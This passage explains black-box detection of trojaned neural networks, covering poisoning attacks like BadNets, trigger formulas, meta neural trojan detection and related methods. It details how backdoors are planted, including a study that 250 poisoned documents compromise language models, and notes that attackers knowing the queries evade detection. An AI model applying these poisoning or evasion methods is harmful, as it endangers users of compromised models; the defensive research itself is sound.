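# Learned query inputs for black-box trojan detection: meta neural trojan detection and universal litmus patterns

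## What is a trojaned network, and why try to detect it by asking it questions?

A trojaned neural network, also called backdoored or poisoned, works normally unless its input contains a secret pattern called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the network gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. Neural networks are built by a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the network's answers fit a collection of examples. The finished weights mean little to a human reader, so a hidden behaviour is hard to find by inspecting them.

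Since 2019, one family of detectors has worked by submitting a few artificial inputs to the suspect network and passing its outputs to a second program, which scores the network as clean or trojaned. An optimisation procedure produces the inputs and the second program together. The two main detectors of this kind are meta neural trojan detection (MNTD), introduced in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), and universal litmus patterns (ULPs), introduced in *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019).

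### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example of a trojan in *BadNets*. They used a traffic-sign detector and 8,612 images of US road signs in three classes (stop, speed-limit and warning). They copied some stop-sign images, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to each copy, changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit", and trained the network with the copies included in the data. Training treats a planted example like any other, so the network also learned to label stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label that the attacker wants the network to give.

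The finished network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the trojan. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Planting a trojan can take very little poisoned data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added 57 poisoned images to a face-recognition network's training set of about 600,000. The added images showed people with a particular pair of sunglasses pasted on, and the trained network then identified more than 90% of test faces with those glasses as the person the attacker wanted to impersonate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks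 on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the larger models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

An attacker with access to a network's weights can change them directly, without touching the training data. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent attacks of this kind need no data or retraining and take less than a tenth of a second.

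### Varieties of attack

Trojans differ in how the trigger changes the network's answer. In a single-target attack, as with the stop sign, the trigger always leads to the same label. These attacks may work on inputs from every class or only on inputs from one source class. This distinction matters when interpreting test results, because Kolouri and colleagues tested ULPs on trojans with a single source class, while Xu and colleagues define a single-target attack as one where any triggered input gets the target label.

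In an all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the network give each class its own wrong label. Gu and colleagues built one for handwritten digits in which a triggered 0 is classified as a 1, a triggered 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack failed on only 0.56% of triggered images. On clean images, the network's error was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of the untrojaned network. Detectors that search for one suspicious target class have trouble with such a network because no single label stands out.

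Triggers also differ in how they change the input. A patch trigger overwrites a small region. If x is the clean image, p the trigger pattern, and m a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else, the triggered image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the patch the image stays as it was; inside, only the pattern remains.

A blended trigger spreads over the whole image instead. Chen and colleagues mixed each photograph x with a second picture k, either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise:

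x′ = α · k + (1 − α) · x

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the cartoon is mixed into the image. At α = 0.2, each pixel's value is 80% original image and 20% cartoon. An attacker can use a small α in the poisoned training images so that a person checking the data notices nothing. The attacker can then use a larger α during the attack, because the success rate rises with α. For these whole-image triggers, 115 poisoned images gave a success rate above 80%.

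### Why ordinary testing misses it

The usual way to check a network is to run it on held-out examples with known answers and count the mistakes. A trojaned network passes this test almost by definition. The attacker wants it to perform well on clean data so that a buyer will accept it, and clean test data contain no trigger to set off the hidden behaviour. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 single-target attacks on the ten digits (every source digit paired with every other digit as the target). The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the network without a trojan, and in some cases it was lower. A buyer can't detect a trojan from a difference that small, since two training runs without a trojan can easily differ by as much.

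There are far too many possible triggers for a tester to try them all. A black-and-white patch of 5 by 5 pixels can have 2²⁵ patterns, about 34 million, and it fits in 576 positions on a 28-by-28-pixel digit image, which makes about 19 billion candidates. Allowing colours, other sizes or blending adds more. The tester would also need to try each candidate on images of the right source class.

People who get a network from somebody else are the most exposed. Gu and colleagues describe a user who pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts the result if it reaches an agreed accuracy on the user's own test set, and another who downloads a finished network from a public repository and adapts it. Downloading is now the normal way to get a model, and the sharing platform Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million of them. Many come without their training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence*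 (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed training data made up 79.3% of the platform's downloads in 2022 and only 39% in 2025. Even a published dataset would not prove that a model is clean, because an attacker can publish the clean version and train on the poisoned one.

### Where a defender can look

Xu and colleagues sort detectors by what they examine. Dataset-level detection searches the training data for poisoned examples. One such method records a network's internal activity on each training example and looks for a separate cluster within a class, since a stop sign with a sticker should produce different activity from a real speed-limit sign even when the network labels both "speed limit". Input-level detection runs while the network is in use and tries to catch each triggered input as it arrives, for example by superimposing other images on it and checking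 how the prediction changes. Model-level detection classifies the whole network as clean or trojaned. Yu and colleagues still use essentially the same division in 2026.

MNTD and ULPs both work at the level of the model, which Xu and colleagues consider the most generally applicable. They argue that dataset-level detection can't catch an attacker who edits the weights directly, and that a buyer without the training data can't use it at all. Input-level detection adds work to every prediction, while a model-level check happens once. Model-level detection does seem more convenient, but it has less evidence to work with. A dataset-level detector has access to the poisoned examples, and an input-level detector will receive the trigger if anyone ever uses it. A model-level detector has to classify the network without a single triggered input, and if it wrongly passes one, there is no later check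 to stop the attack.

Detectors also differ in the access they need. With white-box access, the defender can read the weights and all the internal activity. With black-box access, the defender can only submit inputs, called queries, and read the output scores, as a customer of an online service might. Xu and colleagues define black-box access so that each query returns a score for every class, not just the name of the highest-scoring one.

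These scores can be logits or probabilities. A classifier first computes a logit for each class, which is a raw score that can be any number. It then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities, so the conversion loses the overall level of the scores. ULPs use the logits, which still contain this information.

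### Learning to judge a network from its answers

No known formula distinguishes a trojaned network's scores on a few queries from a clean network's, so the defender learns the difference from example networks. The defender trains these networks, called shadow models, some on clean data and some on data poisoned with triggers the defender created. The network under inspection is called the target model, a term separate from the target class of an attack.

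The idea is older than its use against trojans. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) wanted to find out whether a given record was in a network's training data. They trained shadow models on their own data, so they knew which records each one had trained on, and labelled the shadow models' outputs "in" or "out". A classifier trained on these labelled outputs also worked on the target model. They explained that similar models, trained on similar data, behave in similar ways.

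Trojan detection follows the same steps. Each shadow model f has a label b, which is 1 if the defender trojaned it and 0 if not. A fixed procedure F turns each network into a list of numbers F(f), and the defender trains an ordinary classifier to predict b from F(f). Researchers call this a meta-classifier because it classifies networks instead of images or sounds. To inspect a target model, the defender computes the same list for it and runs the meta-classifier on that list to get a score.

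A network's weights are an awkward choice for F because, as Kolouri and colleagues point out, two networks for the same task can have different numbers of layers and neurons. Using the network's answers to a fixed set of queries avoids this problem. Ten queries to a ten-class network give 100 numbers, whatever its architecture.

The usual measure of how well a meta-classifier separates the two groups is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Say three clean networks score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three trojaned networks score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. That makes nine pairs of one trojaned and one clean network:

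| Trojaned network's score | Clean scores below it | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1, 0.3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 3 of 3 |

Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would give 1.

The AUC measures only the ranking, and a defender who has to accept or reject a network also needs a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector in the example misses one trojaned network and raises one false alarm. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 catches all three trojans, still with one false alarm. The AUC also does not depend on how rare trojans are. In a repository of 1,000 networks with one trojaned, a detector that catches 90% of trojans and wrongly flags 5% of clean networks will flag about 50 clean networks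 and probably the trojaned one. So a detector can have a high AUC even though most of its alarms are false.

### Searching for the trigger instead

The main alternative at the model level is to reconstruct the trigger, and the best-known method is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). It relies on a shortcut that the trojan creates. A small patch is enough to move almost any image into the target class, whereas moving images into an ordinary class takes much larger changes. Neural Cleanse treats each label in turn as a possible target. Using a set of clean images, it searches for a mask m and a pattern p that send nearly all of them to that label, with a penalty on the size of the mask to keep the patch small. It then looks for a label whose candidate trigger is abnormally small compared with the rest. In tests on six trojaned networks it found the right label every time, though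 on a face recogniser with 1,283 labels it also flagged 23 that were not targets. A successful search identifies the target class and an approximate trigger, which help in repairing the network. But the search needs clean images and white-box access, and Xu and colleagues object that the shortcut assumption fails for all-to-all attacks, where triggered images do not all go to one label. The search must also be repeated for every label of every suspect network, which took 5.2 hours for the face recogniser.

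MNTD and ULPs move the optimisation to an earlier stage. The defender optimises once, on shadow models known to be clean or trojaned, to produce a few fixed queries and a meta-classifier for the responses. Checking a new suspect network then takes only one run per query, with no further search. Kolouri and colleagues compare this to a litmus test, in which the same strip of paper works for any liquid. The comparison holds only if queries that distinguish clean from trojaned shadow models also do so for networks that someone else trained.

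## How can queries and a classifier be trained together?

Xu and colleagues adapted their way of optimising queries from a method for a different problem. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) studied how much an outsider can learn about a hidden network by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. Companies often keep a network's design and training data secret, partly because these are valuable and partly because an attacker who knows them can fool the network more easily. Oh and colleagues' methods, which share the name kennen, train a classifier to predict such secrets from a network's outputs. This classifier, which they called a metamodel, is the same kind of program as the meta-classifier in trojan detection.

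### Eleven thousand digit classifiers

A classifier of networks needs a large collection of networks to learn from. Oh and colleagues used classifiers for MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, because each takes only about five minutes to train. Each network has two to four convolutional layers, which respond to small local patterns, then two to four fully connected layers, and a final layer with ten outputs, one per digit. The researchers varied the networks' design, training procedure and training data. These options allow 18,144 combinations, and using 1,000 random seeds for each gives about 18 million possible networks.

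They trained 10,000 of these, which took 40 days of graphics-processor time. To make the pool resemble classifiers people might use, they threw out every network with an accuracy below 98%, leaving 8,582. Combining networks that differed only in their random seed into ensembles (groups that act as a single classifier) brought the total to 11,282. They trained the metamodel on 5,000 of them and tested it on another 1,000, which they treated as black boxes.

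These networks were hard to tell apart by accuracy. For example, those trained with dropout averaged 98.7% and those trained without it averaged 98.6%. A defender has the same difficulty telling trojaned networks from clean ones.

### Fixed images, a learned image, or both

The simplest version of the method, kennen-o, learns only to interpret outputs. It submits the same random selection of real digit images to every network. With 100 images and ten output probabilities per image, each network produces 1,000 numbers, and the metamodel uses them to predict all twelve attributes at once. The metamodel is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. In early trials it did better than a linear classifier.

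The kennen-i method learns the input and uses no separate classifier. It optimises a single image so that the digit a network assigns to it reveals one attribute of the network. For max-pooling, a common way of shrinking an image inside a network, the goal was an image that networks with max-pooling classify as a 1 and networks without it classify as a 0. The image starts as an ordinary handwritten digit, and gradient descent changes its pixels until as many training networks as possible give the desired digit. The finished image correctly showed whether a test network used max-pooling in 94.8% of cases, although nobody had trained the test networks to signal anything about their design. But each image can reveal only one attribute, which can have at most ten possible values because there are only ten digits. Over all twelve attributes, kennen-i averaged 52.7%, which was still better than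 the 39.5% kennen-o achieved with 100 real images when it received only each network's top digit.

The combined version, kennen-io, learns both the images and the metamodel that interprets the outputs. This removes the limit of one attribute per image and allows many learned images to work together. The table gives the accuracy for each attribute with 100 queries and full output probabilities, in per cent:

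| Attribute | Possible values | Chance | kennen-o | kennen-io |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its output) | ReLU, PReLU, ELU, tanh | 25.0 | 80.6 | 88.4 |
| Dropout (switching off random neurons during training) | yes, no | 50.0 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Max-pooling | yes, no | 50.0 | 94.9 | 99.5 |
| Width of the convolution filters, in pixels | 3, 5 | 50.0 | 84.6 | 97.7 |
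| Convolutional layers | 2, 3, 4 | 33.3 | 67.1 | 80.3 |
| Fully connected layers | 2, 3, 4 | 33.3 | 77.3 | 80.2 |
| Number of weights | eight size bands | 12.5 | 41.7 | 45.2 |
| Ensemble | yes, no | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.2 |
| Training algorithm | SGD, Adam, RMSprop | 33.3 | 71.8 | 79.3 |
| Batch size (examples per training step) | 64, 128, 256 | 33.3 | 50.4 | 54.3 |
| Amount of training data | all, half, quarter | 33.3 | 73.8 | 84.8 |
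| Which part of the data | seven subsets | 14.3 | 90.0 | 95.6 |
| **Average** | | **34.9** | **73.4** | **80.1** |

Most of the improvement over chance comes from the classifier, which raises average accuracy from 34.9% to 73.4% with ordinary digits as queries. Learning the query images adds another 6.7 points. The gain from learning them is largest for filter width and the number of convolutional layers, about 13 points each, and small for dropout, where kennen-o had little room to improve.

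To test whether a lucky choice of real images could match kennen-io, Oh and colleagues drew 100 random sets of images at each of several set sizes and trained a new kennen-o on every set. Results hardly varied from set to set, and kennen-io beat all 100 sets at every size. Some of the gain may come from longer training, though, because the researchers trained kennen-o for 200 passes through the training networks, while kennen-io started from a trained kennen-o and continued for another 200.

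The metamodel's mistakes suggest that it had learned something real about the networks. It confused two layers with three more often than with four, as one would expect if the outputs change gradually with depth. But it needs suitable networks to learn from. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *DREAM* that kennen's average accuracy fell from about 80% to about 40%, close to chance, when the target was trained on images in a different style from those used for the training networks.

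### The joint objective

Trojan detection replaces the twelve attributes with a single one: is the network trojaned or not? Let f₁, …, fₘ be the shadow models, bᵢ the label of each (1 for trojaned, 0 for clean), x₁, …, xₖ the k queries and M the meta-classifier, whose own weights are θ. Training then looks for the queries and weights that give

minimum over x₁, …, xₖ and θ of  Σᵢ L( M( fᵢ(x₁), …, fᵢ(xₖ); θ ), bᵢ )

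The inner part joins a shadow model's outputs on all k queries into one list and computes a score from it. The loss L measures how far that score is from the right label, and the sum runs over all the shadow models. MNTD uses this objective unchanged, and Kolouri and colleagues add a term that keeps the queries smooth.

With fixed queries, the defender minimizes over θ alone. This takes much less computation, because the defender can run every shadow model once, store the outputs and train the meta-classifier on them. If the queries are trained too, they change at every step, and the shadow models have to run again. Oh and colleagues used only kennen-o on 19 much larger classifiers of everyday photographs, citing the computation required. With 100 queries, kennen-o identified which of five design families a network belonged to in 90.4% of cases, against 20% by chance.

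In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) used the same joint training in reinforcement learning, where a network chooses actions and collects rewards. They predicted how much reward a network would earn from its outputs on a few learned inputs. They also point out that these inputs can count as weights of the classifier. If a network's output is just a weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … , the weights and inputs play the same part in the formula. Submitting the query x therefore gives the same number as feeding the network's weights into a neuron whose own weights are x. So k queries act as a first layer of k neurons that takes the network's weights as input, even though the person submitting the queries never sees those weights. The equivalence is not exact for networks with several layers, but the defender can still train the queries in the same way as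 the classifier's other weights.

### One training step

Harb and colleagues write the procedure out as a short loop. Applied to trojan detection, each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a batch of shadow models, some clean and some trojaned.
2. Run each one on all k queries and join its outputs into a list. With c classes, the list has k × c numbers.
3. Run the meta-classifier on each list and compute the loss from the known labels.
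4. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight of the meta-classifier and each pixel of each query.
5. Change the weights and the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Leave the shadow models as they are.

The gradient for the pixels comes from the chain rule, which multiplies the effects along a chain of calculations. Suppose the meta-classifier first computes a raw score aᵢ for shadow model i and then turns it into a probability, sᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ)). With the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, called binary cross-entropy, the loss is −log sᵢ for a trojaned network and −log(1 − sᵢ) for a clean one. In both cases its derivative with respect to aᵢ is simply sᵢ − bᵢ. The gradient for query xⱼ is then

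∂Lᵢ/∂xⱼ = (sᵢ − bᵢ) · Jᵢⱼᵀ gᵢⱼ

The factor sᵢ − bᵢ is the meta-classifier's error. It is negative for a trojaned network, positive for a clean one, and close to zero for a network the meta-classifier scores correctly, so the networks it gets wrong have the most influence on the queries. The vector gᵢⱼ, from the meta-classifier, contains the change in the raw score for a small change in each of the c outputs on query j. The matrix Jᵢⱼ, from the shadow model, contains the change in each output for a small change in each pixel. For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels and ten classes, it has 10 rows and 784 columns. Multiplying its transpose by gᵢⱼ gives one number per pixel.

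The query's total gradient is the sum of these gradients over the batch. A gradient descent step changes the pixels to raise the scores of trojaned networks and lower those of clean ones. If changing a pixel would raise both kinds of score equally, the contributions tend to cancel and the pixel changes little.

In practice, the computer avoids writing out the matrix J by working backwards through the shadow model one layer at a time, as in ordinary training. Consider a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU activation function). To take a gradient back through this layer, the computer sets the gradient's entries for the zeroed neurons to zero, then multiplies by Wᵀ. It repeats this for each layer until it reaches the pixels. Ordinary training also uses this backward pass to compute gradients for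 the weights and update them, but here the weights stay frozen. Oh and colleagues observe that optimising the single image in kennen-i is the same problem as training a digit classifier, except that the attribute replaces the digit label, the average runs over networks instead of images, and the image changes instead of the network.

A gradient step can move a pixel's value outside the permitted range, so Oh and colleagues reset any such value to the nearest permitted one after each step. The queries remain valid images, but they look unnatural, and the operator of an online service might notice them.

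Joint training is also complicated because the meta-classifier is trained on the outputs for one set of queries, and then the queries change. To handle this, Oh and colleagues first trained the metamodel alone on fixed real images, then alternated between updating the images for 50 passes and the metamodel for 50. Xu and colleagues instead started from random noise and optimised the queries and the meta-classifier simultaneously.

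Learned queries can also overfit, working well on the networks in the training set but less well on new ones. A hundred digit-sized queries contain 78,400 adjustable pixel values, and kennen-io fitted them to only 5,000 networks. It still beat random images on new networks, but learned queries do not always do so. In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) tried the same design on other problems and found that directly optimised queries did about as well as random synthetic inputs. In one test, each network stored a single picture of a piece of clothing, and the classifier had to name the type of clothing. With 128 queries, it was right 80.8% of the time using optimised queries and 85.6% using random ones. Kahana and colleagues suspected overfitting, so they replaced the separately adjustable queries with queries from a shared generator,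 which limits the patterns the queries can take. Accuracy rose to 87.7%. A test of learned queries therefore needs both random queries for comparison and networks that were not used in training.

### Why the target model can stay a black box

The backward pass multiplies by each layer's weights, so the defender needs the weights of the shadow models. The defender has these weights, having trained the models. The queries and the meta-classifier are fully trained before the defender scores a suspect network, and scoring requires no gradients. Oh and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both stress that black-box access to the target model is therefore enough.

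The target model couldn't contribute to the training anyway, because its label is what the defender wants to find out, and the loss can't be computed without a label.

If the shadow models were also black boxes, the defender could still estimate each gradient by changing one pixel at a time and recording the effect on the outputs. For a digit image, this would take at least 784 extra runs per query, for every shadow model and at every training step. The backward pass computes the gradient for all the pixels at once.

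The method requires shadow models that gradients can pass through, as they can in ordinary neural networks. Kennen-o doesn't require this and also works on other kinds of classifier. The inputs must also be numbers that can change by small amounts, such as pixels or sound signals. Words are discrete, so for a classifier of film reviews, Xu and colleagues instead optimise the lists of numbers into which the network converts words. This requires some white-box access to the target model, because they must feed the lists in after its word-conversion layer.

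### A toy example

The following invented example shows how the training moves a query. Let the input be a single number x instead of an image. Clean networks output 0 for every x. A trojaned network has its trigger at some number t and outputs

f(x) = e^(−(x − t)²)

which equals 1 at the trigger and falls towards 0 on either side.

Suppose the trigger is at t = 3 and the query starts at x = 1. The trojaned network's output is e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, so it is barely distinguishable from a clean network's. But the output has a positive slope there, 2(t − x) · f(x), or about 0.073, so a slightly larger x gives a slightly larger output.

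Take a meta-classifier with the raw score a = w · f(x) + v, starting at w = 1 and v = 0. It gives the clean network a probability of 0.5 of being trojaned and the trojaned network a probability of 0.505. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss for the query is the error times w times the slope:

(0.505 − 1) × 1 × 0.073 ≈ −0.036

The clean network contributes nothing to the query's update because its slope is zero. With a step size of 1, the query moves from 1 to 1.036, towards the trigger. In the same step, w rises by about 0.009, because a larger w would also separate the two networks better. Each change makes the other faster, since a query closer to the trigger produces a larger output, which lets the meta-classifier learn faster, and a larger w makes the next change to the query larger. By x = 2, the trojaned network's slope has grown tenfold, to 0.74. At x = 3, the trojaned network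 outputs 1 and the clean one outputs 0, and a meta-classifier with w = 10 and v = −5 gives them probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007.

A query that starts at x = −1 hardly moves, because the slope there is less than one millionth. If w starts at −1, the same calculation gives a gradient of about +0.037, and the query moves away from the trigger until w becomes positive. Training the meta-classifier for a while before moving the queries, as in kennen-io, would avoid this initial movement in the wrong direction.

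Suppose two trojaned networks have different triggers. If the triggers are at 3 and 4, a single query at 3.5 works for both, since each network outputs 0.78 there. The meta-classifier with w = 10 and v = −5 would give both a probability of 0.94. If the triggers are at 3 and 8, a query at the midpoint, 5.5, is useless because both networks output only 0.002 there. The same meta-classifier gives them a probability of 0.007, about the same as for a clean network. A much larger w could in principle separate 0.002 from exactly 0, but real clean networks differ from one another, and their differences would hide such a small signal.

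Here the defender needs two queries, one at 3 and one at 8. The first trojaned network then outputs 1 and 0, the second outputs 0 and 1, and a clean network outputs 0 and 0, so a meta-classifier that adds the two outputs can detect both trojans. Training does not always produce this arrangement. A query that starts at 5 moves towards 3, because the slope from the nearer trigger is about 100 times the slope from the other. If both queries start below 5.5, both will probably end up near 3, with no query near the trigger at 8. Spreading out the starting points makes this less likely.

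### Triggers that no query reaches

The toy trojan is easy to find because its output rises gradually as the query approaches the trigger. A trojan with a sharper response is harder to find. Suppose its output is 1 − 10 · |x − t| within 0.1 of the trigger t and 0 everywhere else. If the trigger is at 4, a query at 3.5 gets the same output as from a clean network. The slope there is also zero, so it gives training no direction in which to move the query.

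Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, proved that hats like this are always possible for networks with the ReLU activation function. For any finite set of queries, two different networks with only three hidden neurons each can give identical outputs on all of them. The proof fits the hats into gaps between the queries. So no finite set of queries can guarantee that a ReLU network is clean.

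Sarangi and colleagues proved that if a network has q adjustable weights and a smooth activation function such as tanh, its outputs on almost any 2q + 1 queries determine its output on every input. That is far more queries than anyone uses in practice. Even the smallest digit classifiers in the kennen pool have about 16,000 weights, so they would need about 33,000 queries instead of 100. A trojan detector has an easier task because it only has to sort networks into two groups. A few queries can be enough if the trojans that attackers actually plant change the outputs on those queries.

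Sarangi and colleagues also offer a weaker guarantee for ReLU networks, which is that if two networks agree on enough randomly drawn inputs, they are probably close on average. This guarantee helps little against trojans, because a trojaned network can be very close to a clean one on average, and randomly drawn inputs will almost never contain the trigger.

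## How does meta neural trojan detection work?

No finite set of queries can expose every possible trojan, so a practical detector has to concentrate on the trojans that attackers are likely to plant. In MNTD, the defender trains thousands of small networks, half of them with trojans of many different kinds, and then uses the joint objective described above to tune ten queries and a meta-classifier to tell the two halves apart. The new part is how Xu and colleagues let a defender who knows nothing about the attack produce useful trojaned networks.

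### What the defender has

In this setting, the attacker can use all the training data, edit the weights directly and choose a trigger of any shape, size and position. The defender has only black-box access to the target model and a small set of clean examples for the same task, none of which the attacker used. Xu and colleagues envision the defender as a marketplace that checks the networks it offers, or a customer with too little data to train a good network.

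MNTD was tested on five tasks. Two involve classifying images: the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as "airplane" and "frog". The other three are recognising ten spoken commands in one-second recordings, telling homes from businesses using Irish electricity meter readings, and sorting film reviews into positive and negative. For each task, the attacker got a random half of the training data and the defender got 2%.

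| Task | Attacker's examples | Defender's examples | Accuracy of clean target models | Accuracy of clean shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 30,000 | 1,200 | 98.47% | 95.14% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 25,000 | 1,000 | 61.34% | 39.31% |
| Speech | about 15,400 | about 615 | 83.43% | 66.00% |
| Electricity | about 1,880 | about 75 | 95.88% | 79.71% |
| Film reviews | about 4,800 | about 190 | 74.69% | 72.61% |

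(For electricity, the last two columns give the AUC, because there are many more customers of one kind than of the other.)

The defender's own networks are clearly worse than somebody else's, which is why such a defender would want somebody else's network. MNTD is therefore trained to detect trojans on poor networks and is then used on better ones. In the main tests, though, the defender knows the target model's architecture and uses it for all the shadow models.

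### Jumbo learning

If the defender trained every trojaned shadow model with the same trigger, the queries could simply home in on that trigger and would be of little use against any other. Xu and colleagues therefore draw a new attack at random for each trojaned shadow model, a procedure they call jumbo learning. One formula covers all these attacks:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

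As in the earlier patch formula, x is the clean input, x′ is the triggered version, and m is the mask that sets the trigger's shape and position. The letter t now stands for the trigger pattern. This formula also includes the transparency α, which is the share of the original input that shows through the trigger.

Take a dark pixel with the value x = 0.2, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, and a bright trigger value t = 0.9 at the same place:

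| Where the pixel lies | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the trigger (m = 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Under an opaque patch (m = 1, α = 0) | 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Under a see-through patch (m = 1, α = 0.6) | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.48 |
| Under a faint whole-image blend (m = 1, α = 0.9) | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.27 |

With α = 0, the formula is the same as the patch formula. With m = 1 everywhere, it is Chen and colleagues' formula for a blended trigger, except that α here is the weight of the original picture instead of the added one, so their 0.2 corresponds to 0.8 here.

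The same formula works for sound and electricity data, where the mask marks a stretch of time. Text has no pixels to mix, so the trigger is a word or two inserted into the review.

To make one trojaned shadow model, the defender draws a mask, a pattern, a transparency, a target class and a poisoning rate p. The defender then copies a random share p of the clean examples, applies the formula to the copies, changes their labels to the target class and adds them to the clean data. With 1,000 photographs and p = 0.2, for instance, the shadow model trains on the 1,000 originals and 200 triggered copies. These are the ranges from which the defender draws:

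| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Trigger size, images | a square from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels, at a random position |
| Trigger size, speech | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2 seconds |
| Trigger size, electricity | 1 to 5 consecutive hours |
| Trigger size, text | 1 or 2 words, at a random position |
| Whole-input trigger instead of a local one | 20% of cases |
| Pattern | random pixel values from 0 to 1; random speech and electricity values from 0 to 0.2; random words from the vocabulary |
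| Transparency of a local trigger | 0 in 25% of cases, otherwise 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Transparency of a whole-input trigger | 0.8 to 0.95 |
| Target class | any class, with equal probability |
| Poisoning rate | 5% to 50% |

These rules make about 20% of the trojaned shadow models whole-input blends, 20% opaque patches and 60% see-through patches.

In the main tests, the simulated attacker used only the first two kinds, with size, pattern, target class and poisoning rate drawn from the same ranges. Xu and colleagues ensured that no exact attack setting appeared in both the shadow models and the target models. The main tests therefore measure how well MNTD detects new triggers of familiar kinds. Every trojan in the training collection has a single target class and comes from poisoned data. Separate tests covered unfamiliar trigger shapes, all-to-all attacks and attacks that edit the weights.

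Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prompting the Unseen* that a different detector, BPROM, works without this variety. BPROM also trains a meta-classifier on the joined outputs of shadow models, and it makes its trojans with the same formula, but it needs only one kind of attack and about 20 shadow models. For each network, it learns a border of pixels to place around images from an unrelated dataset so that the network can classify them. Huang and colleagues argue that a trojan makes this adaptation harder because it leaves the target class adjacent to all the others in the network's internal representation. The meta-classifier then uses the network's outputs on the bordered images to detect a trojan.

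BPROM reached an AUC of 100% on CIFAR-10 for both patch and blended triggers, and Huang and colleagues set this against MNTD's published 92% and 95.5%. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two detectors inspected different networks. BPROM also has to learn a new border for each target model by trial and error, which takes many more than ten queries, and it performs poorly on all-to-all attacks. Its results still suggest that the variety in jumbo learning makes up for not knowing what trojaned networks have in common. A few examples may be enough if a defender can identify a common effect and measure it.

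### From shadow models to a score

For each task, Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned shadow models, plus some more for validation. The clean models all learned from the same 2% of the data and differed only in their random starting weights. Without this variation, the meta-classifier could treat any departure from one particular clean model as a sign of a trojan. On digits and photographs, 128 models of each kind already gave good results, and the AUC kept rising as the number of models grew.

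The ten queries start as random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), so at first they look like static. A ten-class network's outputs for these queries give the meta-classifier 100 numbers, while the electricity network, which has a single output, gives it only ten.

The meta-classifier is a small neural network with two fully connected layers. The first computes weighted combinations of the numbers in the list, and the second combines the results into one score. A higher score means the network being tested is more likely to have a trojan.

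The queries and the meta-classifier are both trained with Adam, a version of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.001. Adam divides the step for each number by the recent typical size of that number's gradient, so a query pixel whose gradient is tiny but keeps the same sign can still move at a useful speed. Plain gradient descent would hardly move that pixel, just as it hardly moved the toy example's query that started far from the trigger.

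An attacker who knows the queries and the meta-classifier can train a trojaned network to evade detection. Xu and colleagues found that this works more than 99% of the time, so the defender must keep the queries and the meta-classifier secret or use a randomised variant of MNTD.

### Training on clean networks only

A defender might prefer not to guess at attacks at all. Xu and colleagues also tested a one-class version of MNTD, which trains on clean shadow models alone and flags any network that looks different from them. Let sᵢ be the meta-classifier's score for clean shadow model i, n the number of these models, and ρ a cut-off. Training looks for the queries, the cut-off and the meta-classifier's weights θ that give

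minimum of  ½ · ℓ(θ) + (1/ν) · (1/n) · Σᵢ max(0, ρ − sᵢ) − ρ

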